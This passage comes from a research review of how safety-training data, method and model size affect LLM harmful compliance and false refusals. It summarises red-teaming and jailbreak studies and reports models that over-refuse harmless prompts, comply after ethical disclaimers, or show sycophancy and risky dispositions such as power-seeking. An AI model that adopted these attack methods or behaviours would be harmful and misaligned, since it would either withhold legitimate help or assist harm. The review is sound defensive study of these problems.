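Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the source of the pairs hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the effect seems specific to safety.

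Wang and colleagues think that a model can learn a shortcut when the two answers in each pair come from different models. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, a model can satisfy the DPO objective by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which answers are harmful. With these pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. When the model itself wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier often mislabeled them.

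DPO's weighting would make such a shortcut worse, because a pair contributes little to later updates once its margin has widened, even if it widened through style alone. Pairs can also be too hard to separate if the two answers barely differ in safety or the labels contradict each other. Across the data sets, the safest models were trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate.

The team could not find the cue that the models were using. For one model trained on SafeRLHF's preferred answers and its own answers, harmful compliance was 51%. It was 49% after the team matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance. With only 100 test prompts, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce.

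Wrong labels could instead explain part of the result. All six models had already been through safety training, so many of their own answers were probably safe. A rule that always prefers the outside answer would mark even a good refusal as worse, and DPO would push the model away from refusing. The reward model should have prevented much of this. In the three sets it labelled, the advantage of the model's own answers is only 8 to 14 points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also paired models' own answers with safe ones from another model, but only for prompts that the model being trained had answered unsafely, and DPO made their models safer.

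The ranking also depends on the judge. The team ran a cruder check that counts every answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. By that measure, the models trained on their own answers complied 54% of the time on average, compared with 36% for those trained on the 11-model pool. Training on their own answers seems to have taught the models to reply safely without openly refusing. The study didn't test for false refusals, so it can't show whether the pool made models better at spotting harm or just more likely to refuse.

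### What the safe answer says

A typical safe answer contains a refusal statement, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", and the reasons for refusing. For *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers at the South Korean university POSTECH trained models on the statement alone, the reasons alone, or both. They used SFT on four models that had only been pretrained, mixing general instructions with 256 to 2,048 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection.

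The table gives false refusals, including partial ones, on XSTest's harmless prompts. The first figure in each cell is for 256 safety examples and the second is for 2,048.

| Starting model | Statement only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 84% | 29% → 30% | 61% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44% → 59% | 25% → 32% | 51% → 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 60% | 32% → 40% | 56% → 58% |
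| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% → 80% | 35% → 46% | 63% → 66% |

Models trained on reasons alone refused far fewer harmless prompts at every size. The effect of adding data also depended on its content. For Llama, using eight times as many examples raised false refusals by 32 points when the examples were bare statements and by 1 point when they were reasons.

Training on reasons made the models only slightly less safe. With 2,048 examples, every version complied with at most 4% of openly harmful prompts, although with 512 examples one reasons-only model complied with 12% of the prompts in one test set. On four sets of harder prompts, including jailbreak prompts, the Llama model trained on 256 examples complied 20% of the time after training on reasons, 25% after training on statements and 21% after training on both. Training on reasons therefore made the models better at telling harmful prompts from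 harmless ones, not just less likely to refuse.

Refusal statements cause false refusals partly because they are so repetitive. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, Llama's false refusals rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase is not a refusal. When they kept the reasons but replaced the usual refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones, false refusals fell from 61% to 45%. A fixed opening probably makes it easy for the model to learn to start with that opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and then continue with the sort of text that followed it in training.

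The researchers tested the link to particular words by adding refusal statements only to examples whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, such as those about shooting photos, compared with 88% when no example had a refusal statement. The results for "money" were less clear, because Llama answered 60% of harmless money prompts when no example had a refusal statement, but only 42% when the statements were attached to any of the other four words.

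The specificity of the reasons also affected how often Llama falsely refused prompts. Some reasons were specific, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, while others were generic, such as that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Llama falsely refused 20% of the XSTest prompts after training on specific reasons and 34% after training on generic ones.

OpenAI's safe-completion training goes further and changes what counts as a good response. Under its older approach, the model learned to decide whether a prompt was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead first use SFT to teach three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning with the reward

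r = h × s

Here s is a safety score and h is a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. The safety score is lower for more severe breaches of OpenAI's content policy. An answer can raise its helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work, and each response is scored by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety. With invented scores, a flat refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because it is safe but nearly useless. Step-by-step instructions might get 1 × 0 = 0, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. An overview of well-known methods might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training would favour it.

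The team used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two pairs of models. The first was their matched pair of refusal-trained and safe-completion models, both built like OpenAI's o4-mini. The second was the refusal-trained o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. An AI judge rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4.

| Prompt type | Matched pair: change in safety | Matched pair: change in helpfulness | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3: change in safety |
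|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 points |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 points |

The two comparisons give different results for malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 10 percentage points higher than o3's, but in the matched pair, the new training made little difference. Most of the 10-point gain therefore probably came from other changes between the products. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may also learn safe-completions better, in which case the effect of the training would depend on the model's ability.

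The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the helpfulness scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding advice to its refusals. Human reviewers, who rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, also preferred the safe-completion approach. In the matched pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

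Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. Reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the matched pair, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. The harmful compliance rate does not reflect this kind of improvement when it counts a vague hint and full instructions as the same failure.

### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

A developer can also add harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and pair them with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why models trained to refuse dangerous prompts also refuse these harmless ones.

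Each training example changes the model's parameters in a particular direction, given by its *gradient*. If two prompts have similar gradients, a change that makes the model refuse one will also make it more likely to refuse the other. For a training prompt x and another prompt x′, the approximate relationship is

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how similar the two gradients are. The team estimated K for the first token of the answer, since the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and it stayed high throughout SFT. Ordinary safety training therefore teaches refusal without teaching the model to separate the two kinds of prompt. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing even a plain question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% partway through training.

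Lu and colleagues tried two remedies, both with an SFT stage that used 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. One remedy added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to this mix. Before SFT, the other used the same prompts in a separate *contrastive* stage that trained the model to represent them differently from 500 harmful prompts. OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest because neither remedy used it for training.

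| Model | Training | False refusals, OR-Bench | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 66% | 95% |
| | SFT with harmless examples | 47% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 29% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 41% | 93% |
| | SFT with harmless examples | 41% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 15% | 91% |

The contrastive stage worked better on both models, and it reduced the gradient similarity between the two kinds of prompt, as the theory requires. However, an AI judge preferred the resulting models' answers to ordinary questions over those of the plain SFT models only about 46% of the time.

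Adding harmless examples to the SFT mix helped Qwen but not Llama. One possible reason is that the mix had four refusals for every harmless example. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used equal numbers of each and got a much larger effect.

The LIS data set has 1,200 harmful prompts with safe answers and 1,200 harmless prompts that sound harmful. To choose the harmful prompts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, such as one for financial fraud. They picked prompts that together covered as many safety-related features as possible for their length. For the harmless half, one AI model rewrote prompts until a safety filter flagged them, while another checked that they were still harmless. A human reviewer approved 91% of a sample of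 200.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIS and on several alternatives. The model had already learned to follow instructions but had received no safety training. The rates are averages over several test sets.

| Training data | Examples | Harmful compliance | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
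| Alarming but harmless prompts only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with harmless ones halved false refusals and raised harmful compliance by only about 2 points. The replacement also halved the number of safety examples, but that probably explains little of the drop in false refusals. In the POSTECH experiment, Llama's false refusals were almost the same with 1,024 full safety answers (64%) as with 2,048 (65%).

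In the larger data sets, adding more data with the same kind of content can have little effect. TRIDENT-Edge contains only harmful prompts, and training on all of it instead of an eighth changed both error rates by less than 3 points. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts, and training on a hundred times as much of it lowered both rates. False refusals don't have to rise with the amount of data if the added data also include prompts the model should answer.

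In the same comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, LIS again gave the fewest false refusals, at 15.9%, but its harmful compliance was 9.7%, compared with 5.1% for the equal-sized sample of TRIDENT-Edge. Li and colleagues rank LIS first on a score that combines the two errors, but a developer who cares more about harmful compliance might choose differently.

### What the model read before safety training

Two models can behave alike before preference training and still respond to it differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* made several copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, partway through its training, at about 49 billion tokens. The researchers trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Every copy then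 received the same SFT, which trained it to refuse, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

After SFT, the copy that had finished on web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the one that had finished on safety text refused 88.2%. The DPO pairs rewarded general helpfulness, and training on them lowered the refusal rate as a side effect. The table shows the drop in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

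| Harmful prompts | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Safety text at the end of pretraining thus reduced the loss of refusal by about 8 points. The effect also appeared with GRPO. When the researchers used it to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text copy lost 6.1. A different 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, showed the same pattern under DPO, losing 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text.

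Refusal also held up better when the safety text came last. Two further copies were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by about 21 points on average in the copy that finished on safety text and by about 36 in the copy that finished on web text.

These results are more about refusal than harm. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two copies' answers. The extra safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse.

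The effect also shrank when the model had trained on more text before the last stretch. On the full sets of test prompts, the protection was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, probably because the safety text was then a tiny share of the total. Keeping it at 1% of 4 trillion tokens would take 40 billion tokens, which the researchers did not try.

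Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built safety into pretraining on a far larger scale. They scored 600 billion tokens of web text for harmfulness and had an AI model rewrite harmful passages as explanations of why they were harmful, producing about 100 billion tokens of new text. They also added essays on ethics, invented conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and a tag marking text that might be unsafe. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% without these measures, and false refusals rose modestly.

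That is a drop of 30 points, but Maini and colleagues combined many changes. One of them steers the model away from text likely to lead to the tag as it writes its answers, so the pretraining data may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that the effect at 4 trillion tokens in the OLMo experiment was small because the experiment changed only a small part of pretraining, and that changing much more of it can matter a good deal.

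### Comparison with method and amount

Having some safety data at all has the largest effect on harmful compliance. In Pham and colleagues' SFT experiment, the first 250 examples lowered it by about 44 points. Janiak and colleagues found differences of 2 to 5 points between PPO and DPO on their three sets of harmful prompts. In Wang and colleagues' study, changing who wrote DPO's preference pairs made a difference of 8 to 14 points even when the same reward model labelled the pairs, and about 40 points when a fixed rule labelled them. So after the first few hundred examples, a developer would probably gain more from better data than from more of the same data or from switching between PPO and DPO.

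Content has an even clearer effect on false refusals. With 2,048 examples, Llama's false refusal rate was 54 points higher after training on bare refusal statements than after training on reasons. In Li and colleagues' study, mixing in harmless prompts lowered the false refusal rate by 29 points. Increasing the number of ordinary safety answers, which contain both a statement and reasons, from 256 to 2,048 raised the rate by only 2 to 6 points across the four models. Nguyen and colleagues' models had false refusal rates 4 to 30 points lower with ORPO than with SFT, but the two methods also used different data.

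The effect of the starting model is harder to measure. In the best-controlled experiment, which used very small models, it changed refusals by about 8 points. Models from different families differ in many more ways, and the gaps between them can be much larger, as with Llama and Qwen in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' study. A brief round of SFT can also cause some of the difference, such as the one Xu and colleagues used to match DPO's starting model to its preference pairs. No experiment has yet traced a gap between two model families to a particular part of their pretraining.

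Any such ranking is rough, because the figures come from different models, prompts and judges. The studies also don't show whether content that helps under one training method helps under another. The experiments on reasons and harmless prompts used SFT. Under RLHF, a model could drift back to stock refusals if the reward model scores them highly, as happened in Kim and colleagues' early runs.

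## Studies that vary model size

Size is the easiest property of a starting model to compare, because many developers release model families in several sizes. In some studies, larger models comply with fewer harmful requests than smaller ones, but in others they comply with as many or more.

### Size and training type in one study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) varied both model size and training type, comparing four versions of a model at each of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The plain version was only pretrained and had one sample conversation in its prompt. The prompted version had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, in which an assistant behaved well. In the rejection-sampling version, the prompted model wrote 16 answers to each message and a reward model picked the least harmful. The RLHF version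 was the prompted model trained to score higher on the same reward model.

The team hired 324 people to try to get harmful answers out of these models. These attackers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which version they were talking to. At each turn, they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Afterwards, they rated their success from 0 to 4. The team also scored every answer for harmlessness with a reward model and recorded the worst score in each conversation.

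By that score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. The effect of size therefore depended on the type of training, which is an interaction. Averaging over all four types would understate the benefit of size for the RLHF models and wrongly imply a small benefit for the others.

The attackers' own ratings weaken the evidence for the RLHF trend, because they showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types. RLHF had trained the models to score well on harmlessness, so the larger models may partly have been better at getting high scores from the reward model. The attackers' ratings are not fully reliable either. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among the reviewers and attackers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

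The reward model also grew with the language model, so the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model was trained with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Better reward models probably don't fully explain why larger RLHF models were harder to attack, because rejection sampling used the same reward models and did not become harder to attack with size. But rejection sampling was already the hardest version to attack at every size, so it had less room to improve. Ganguli and colleagues thought it did well largely by being evasive, and they did not measure false refusals.

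The study can't show whether DPO would produce the same trend as RLHF. None of the four versions learned directly from preference pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO a year later. The RLHF trend might come from reinforcement learning itself, or larger models might learn better from any kind of preference training.

### Three later studies

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models with 18 attack methods in *HarmBench*. They found no link between size and harmful compliance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

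The one exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where Qwen's compliance with direct requests rose from 4% at 7B to 26% at 72B. The team suspects that the smaller models couldn't produce the text. For all other requests, the judge counted an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to help, even if the result was wrong, so that a lack of skill would not be mistaken for safety.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, instead found a steep fall as model size increased. The study tested twelve models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 400 plain harmful requests and then on the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts.

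*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found that the larger models in one family, Google's Gemma-3, gave more unsafe answers than the smallest one. It tested them on 1,768 harmful prompts newly written by its own system, so the models can't have seen them in training.

The table shows compliance with harmful requests in two model families from each study. The figures from Mazeika and colleagues cover 200 ordinary harmful requests and exclude those about copyright.

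| Study | Family | Sizes | Prompts | Harmful compliance, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | Human-written jailbreak prompts | 0.1%, 0.6%, 0.0% |
| | Qwen Chat | 7B, 14B, 72B | Human-written jailbreak prompts | 28.4%, 31.5%, 42.2% |
| Pal | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 70B | Published jailbreak prompts | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 7B, 72B | Published jailbreak prompts | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% |
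| Deniz and colleagues | Gemma-3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | New harmful prompts | 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6%, 14.5% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 4B, 9B, 27B | New harmful prompts | 1.4%, 1.3%, 0.9% |

Llama 2's rates here are too close to zero to show a trend. But an automated attack that searches for text to add to each request succeeded 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of the time on the same three models, so the lack of a trend isn't just due to low rates.

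Pal suggests that his results differ partly because most of his small models are much smaller than any in *HarmBench*. That can't be the whole explanation, because the results also differ between 7B and 72B, a range that both studies cover. Over that range, harmful compliance fell by 39 points in Qwen2.5 but rose by 14 points in the original Qwen. The range of sizes also can't explain why the 1B model was the safest Gemma-3, while the smallest Llama and Qwen2.5 models were the least safe in their families.

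He also notes that he used fixed jailbreak prompts, while many of the attacks in *HarmBench* adapt to the model they target. The difference may matter for some attacks. In a study he cites of models distilled from DeepSeek, an adaptive attack worked about 33% of the time at 1.5B and 55% at 32B. But the *HarmBench* figures in the table also come from fixed, human-written prompts, and they don't fall with size either.

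### How much a disguise adds

Jailbreak prompts seem to affect small models far more than large ones. They raised harmful compliance from 11.8% to 70.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and only from 1.8% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. However, the smaller model started from a higher rate, and a change in percentage points depends heavily on the starting rate.

Pal therefore compared the models by their *odds* of complying, which are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the odds rose 18-fold, from about 0.13 (0.118 / 0.882) to about 2.4 (0.708 / 0.292). For Qwen2.5-72B, they rose eightfold, from about 0.018 to 0.144. The natural logarithm of this factor, called the log-odds shift, is 2.9 for the small model and 2.1 for the large one.

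Across the twelve models, the log-odds shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It averaged 2.3 for the six smaller models and 2.0 for the six larger ones. This gap is only slightly larger than chance could explain. The gap would also nearly disappear if the judge had wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as harmful and missed 10% of harmful ones, but nobody measured the judge's error rates on these answers.

There is little evidence that disguising a request works especially well on small models. They were already more likely to comply with the plain requests, and the disguise multiplied the odds of compliance by a broadly similar factor for models of all sizes. Size and disguise therefore interact strongly when compliance is measured in percentage points, but hardly at all when it is measured in log-odds.

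Testing models with plain requests can rank them well but badly understate how often they comply with disguised ones. Pal's models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, but one that complied with 1.8% of plain requests complied with about one in eight disguised requests.

### Garbled replies and unreliable labels

Very small models often write replies that make little sense, which makes their harmful compliance hard to measure. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) found that small models tended to respond to requests for malicious code but often wrote something irrelevant. Such a reply would count as compliance under a judge that looks for a refusal, but not under one that looks for usable help.

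In Pal's test, 31.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies to disguised requests were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. The judge, an AI classifier, labelled at least some of these unclear replies harmful. To see how much this could matter, Pal subtracted each model's share of unclear replies from its harmful compliance rate, as if the judge had wrongly labelled all of them harmful.

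| Model | Where it ran | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Unclear replies | Disguised minus unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Locally | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Locally | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Locally | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Locally | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | Locally | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
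| Qwen2.5-7B | Locally | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | Hosted | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hosted | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 11.2% |

The gap between small and large models remains after this harsh correction, but the trend among the small models mostly disappears. Qwen2.5's rate fell by almost 20 points between 0.5B and 7B before the subtraction, but by less than 1 point after it. Some of the apparent gain in safety among the small models may therefore be a gain in coherence.

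The judge was also least reliable where harmful compliance was highest. One person rechecked about 80 replies from each model, and Pal measured agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B but 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, kappa fell almost linearly as harmful compliance on disguised requests rose (correlation −0.96). Kappa doesn't show whether the judge marked too many replies as harmful or too few, so the true rates for small models could be higher or lower than reported.

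Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, is the clearest exception to the size trend. It complied with 25.4% of disguised requests, less than half the rate of the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Pal considers this gap fragile because it depends on how one scores unclear replies. But after he subtracts those replies, Phi-3.5-mini's rate is 16.2% and the other small models' rates are 36% to 44%, so the gap holds up fairly well.

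Pal also compared the internal activity of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B when they refused and when they complied. In Phi-3.5-mini, the two kinds of activity stayed clearly separate even on disguised requests, while in Qwen2.5-0.5B they became almost indistinguishable. Because the comparison covers only two models, and Phi-3.5-mini is nearly eight times the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, it can't show whether training or size caused the difference.

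### Compression and hosting

Pal ran all the models under 8B parameters locally on a free Google processor, with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, and used hosting services for the larger ones. Compression can change how a model refuses, though earlier work suggests that the effect is usually mild at 4 bits. Hosting services may also add their own filters. The models also chose words with different amounts of randomness. Phi-3.5-mini was the only local model that Pal lists as always choosing the most likely next token, which might have helped it.

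Model size and treatment are almost completely confounded, because every small model had one treatment and every large model had the other. The gap that remains after correcting for unclear replies falls between 7B and 70B, where the treatment changed, so either size or treatment could explain it. Running one model with both treatments would have measured the treatment's effect, but Pal did not do this.

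Results for two models suggest that hosting and compression don't fully explain the differences in safety. Phi-3.5-mini did well despite being compressed, and Mixtral-8x7B did badly despite being hosted. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token, though, so it may behave more like a smaller model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found Qwen-2.5-72B safer than Qwen-2.5-7B before doing any training of their own. The fall within Qwen2.5 is therefore probably real, even if it is smaller than Pal's figures indicate.

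If so, something else must explain the contrast with the original Qwen, most likely training. Qwen2.5 is a later generation than the Qwen models in *HarmBench*, and its developers may have changed how much safety training each size received. Models that share a family name may not have been trained the same way. Pal's Llama series, for example, combines small models from version 3.2 with a large one from version 3.1.

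### Larger models that refuse less

In the Gemma-3 results, larger models appear clearly less safe. Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful help in full. When asked for help manipulating a colleague, the 27B model gave a strong warning followed by step-by-step advice, while the 1B model flatly refused.

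However, the larger models also refused fewer harmless requests. On new harmless prompts that sound risky, the false refusal rate was 3.7% at 1B and 0.3% at 27B. On a set of older tests, it fell from 15.7% to 5.4%. Both error rates changed as one would expect if the larger models were simply less likely to refuse. The 27B model may detect harm at least as well as the 1B model and still help more often.

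Across all 24 models in the study, those that gave fewer unsafe answers to harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Qwen3.5 family is the most extreme example. Its models gave unsafe answers to about 1% of harmful prompts at every size, but the 4B model refused 21% of harmless prompts. The 27B model refused 16% and was no less safe, so in this family the larger model was somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

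The size of the Gemma-3 effect is uncertain because Deniz and colleagues give inconsistent unsafe rates for the 27B model. The rate is 14.5% in the main results, but a table comparing two judges implies about 86% with the judge used for those results and 25% with the other. They do not explain the discrepancy. All three figures are above the 6.2% reported for the 1B model, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

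The choice of prompts can also hide or create a trend. On the older safety tests, where nearly every model scores well, Gemma-3's safe rate fell only from 93.3% at 1B to 92.2% at 27B. On the new prompts, it fell by 8 points.

*Willing but Unable* (2026) reports refusal rates for one family of coding models. On prompts about larger web applications, the rate rose with model size, from 0% at 3B to 73% at 7B and 100% at 14B. On prompts about short pieces of code, the rates were 7%, 5% and 100%, so someone who tested only those prompts would conclude that the 7B model almost never refuses.

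### The effort needed to reach a fixed target

The studies so far compare the behavior of different-sized models after whatever training their developers gave them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring how much training each size needs to reach the same safety target. If a large model complies less with risky prompts because its developer spent more on safety, this measure would record the extra spending instead of attributing the lower compliance to size.

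The proposal assumes that effort follows a power law:

B = a × N^α

In the equation B = aN^α, B is the effort needed to reduce a model's rate of bad answers to a chosen level by a stated method, N is the model's size, and a is a constant. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the effort. Pretraining that model on the same text also takes about ten times as much compute, so the share of the budget spent on safety stays the same. As models grow, that share shrinks if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1.

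Canale estimated exponents in two preregistered studies, publishing his methods and decision rules before seeing the results. In one, he reanalysed data on small Pythia models that had been trained to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then to resist attacks designed to fool them. The target was to cut the attacks' success rate to 10%. In the other, he trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5 himself, using questions with two possible answers.

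| Problem that training had to correct | Model sizes | Exponent for computing effort | Interval used for the verdict | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| False answers to factual questions | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
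| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |

For risky dispositions, the computing needed for safety training grows with parameter count to the power 0.48. A Qwen2.5 model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about three times (10^0.48) as much as one with 7 billion. Each training example takes about ten times as much computing to process on the larger model, so that model would need only about 30% as many examples. This is consistent with Meta's experience with Llama 3, whose smaller model needed a larger share of safety data.

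By Canale's rules, correcting attacks, risky dispositions and false answers takes relatively fewer resources as models grow. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because its interval extends well above and below 1. Two extra training runs at 72B lowered the estimate to 0.83 but left the result undetermined.

A single exponent may understate the effort needed for large models. When Canale fitted risky dispositions using only models of 7B and above, the exponent rose to 0.59, which would make the effort for the 70-billion-parameter model about four times as large instead of three. His estimate of the slope at 72B is 0.99, with a wide margin of error. Much of the apparent advantage of size comes from the smallest models, which were unusually hard to correct. The 0.5B model usually lost too much general ability before it reached the target.

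The spam result has a similar weakness. The smallest classifiers went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, with attacks that grew stronger over the rounds. This probably inflated the compute figure for small models and so lowered the exponent. When the models trained on a weaker kind of attack, none of them reached the target, so the exponent depends on the training method as much as on the problem.

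The Qwen2.5 experiment also suggests that a more common problem is not necessarily harder to correct. Before the extra training, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but in most runs the largest did not need more examples to correct this. Similarly, a larger Gemma-3 model that complies more often as released might still need fewer examples to learn to refuse.

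That remains a guess, because Canale did not measure refusal of harmful requests. He tried jailbreak prompts during development but dropped them before registering the study. The classifiers only labeled text, and the Qwen2.5 models only chose between two answers, so neither study set a limit on false refusals. Canale's full proposal includes such a limit, but nobody has carried it out yet.

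## What comparisons of released models show

Training several models to compare them is expensive, so many researchers instead test models that companies have already released. They give every model the same prompts and look for patterns by developer, size or published training recipe. These comparisons cover models that people use and that are larger than most researchers could train. But the researchers did not choose how each company trained its models, so any pattern they find is subject to confounding.

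### Differences between families

In a May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas collected 7.1 million responses from about twenty open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless prompts about demographic groups) and BOLD (harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). They conclude that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, and that training after pretraining therefore matters more than size or architecture.

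Their statistical test of this claim compares two model families on ToxiGen. The rates below cover three generations of each family and reproduce the test's result for false refusals.

| Model | False refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 0.11% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24% | 0.02% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67% | 0.02% |
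| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.01% |

If the two families had the same average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time for false refusals (p = 0.07) and 14% of the time for harmful compliance (p = 0.14). Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold, but with three models per family, the test could easily miss a real difference. Harmful compliance was also close to zero in all six models, leaving little room for the families to differ on that measure.

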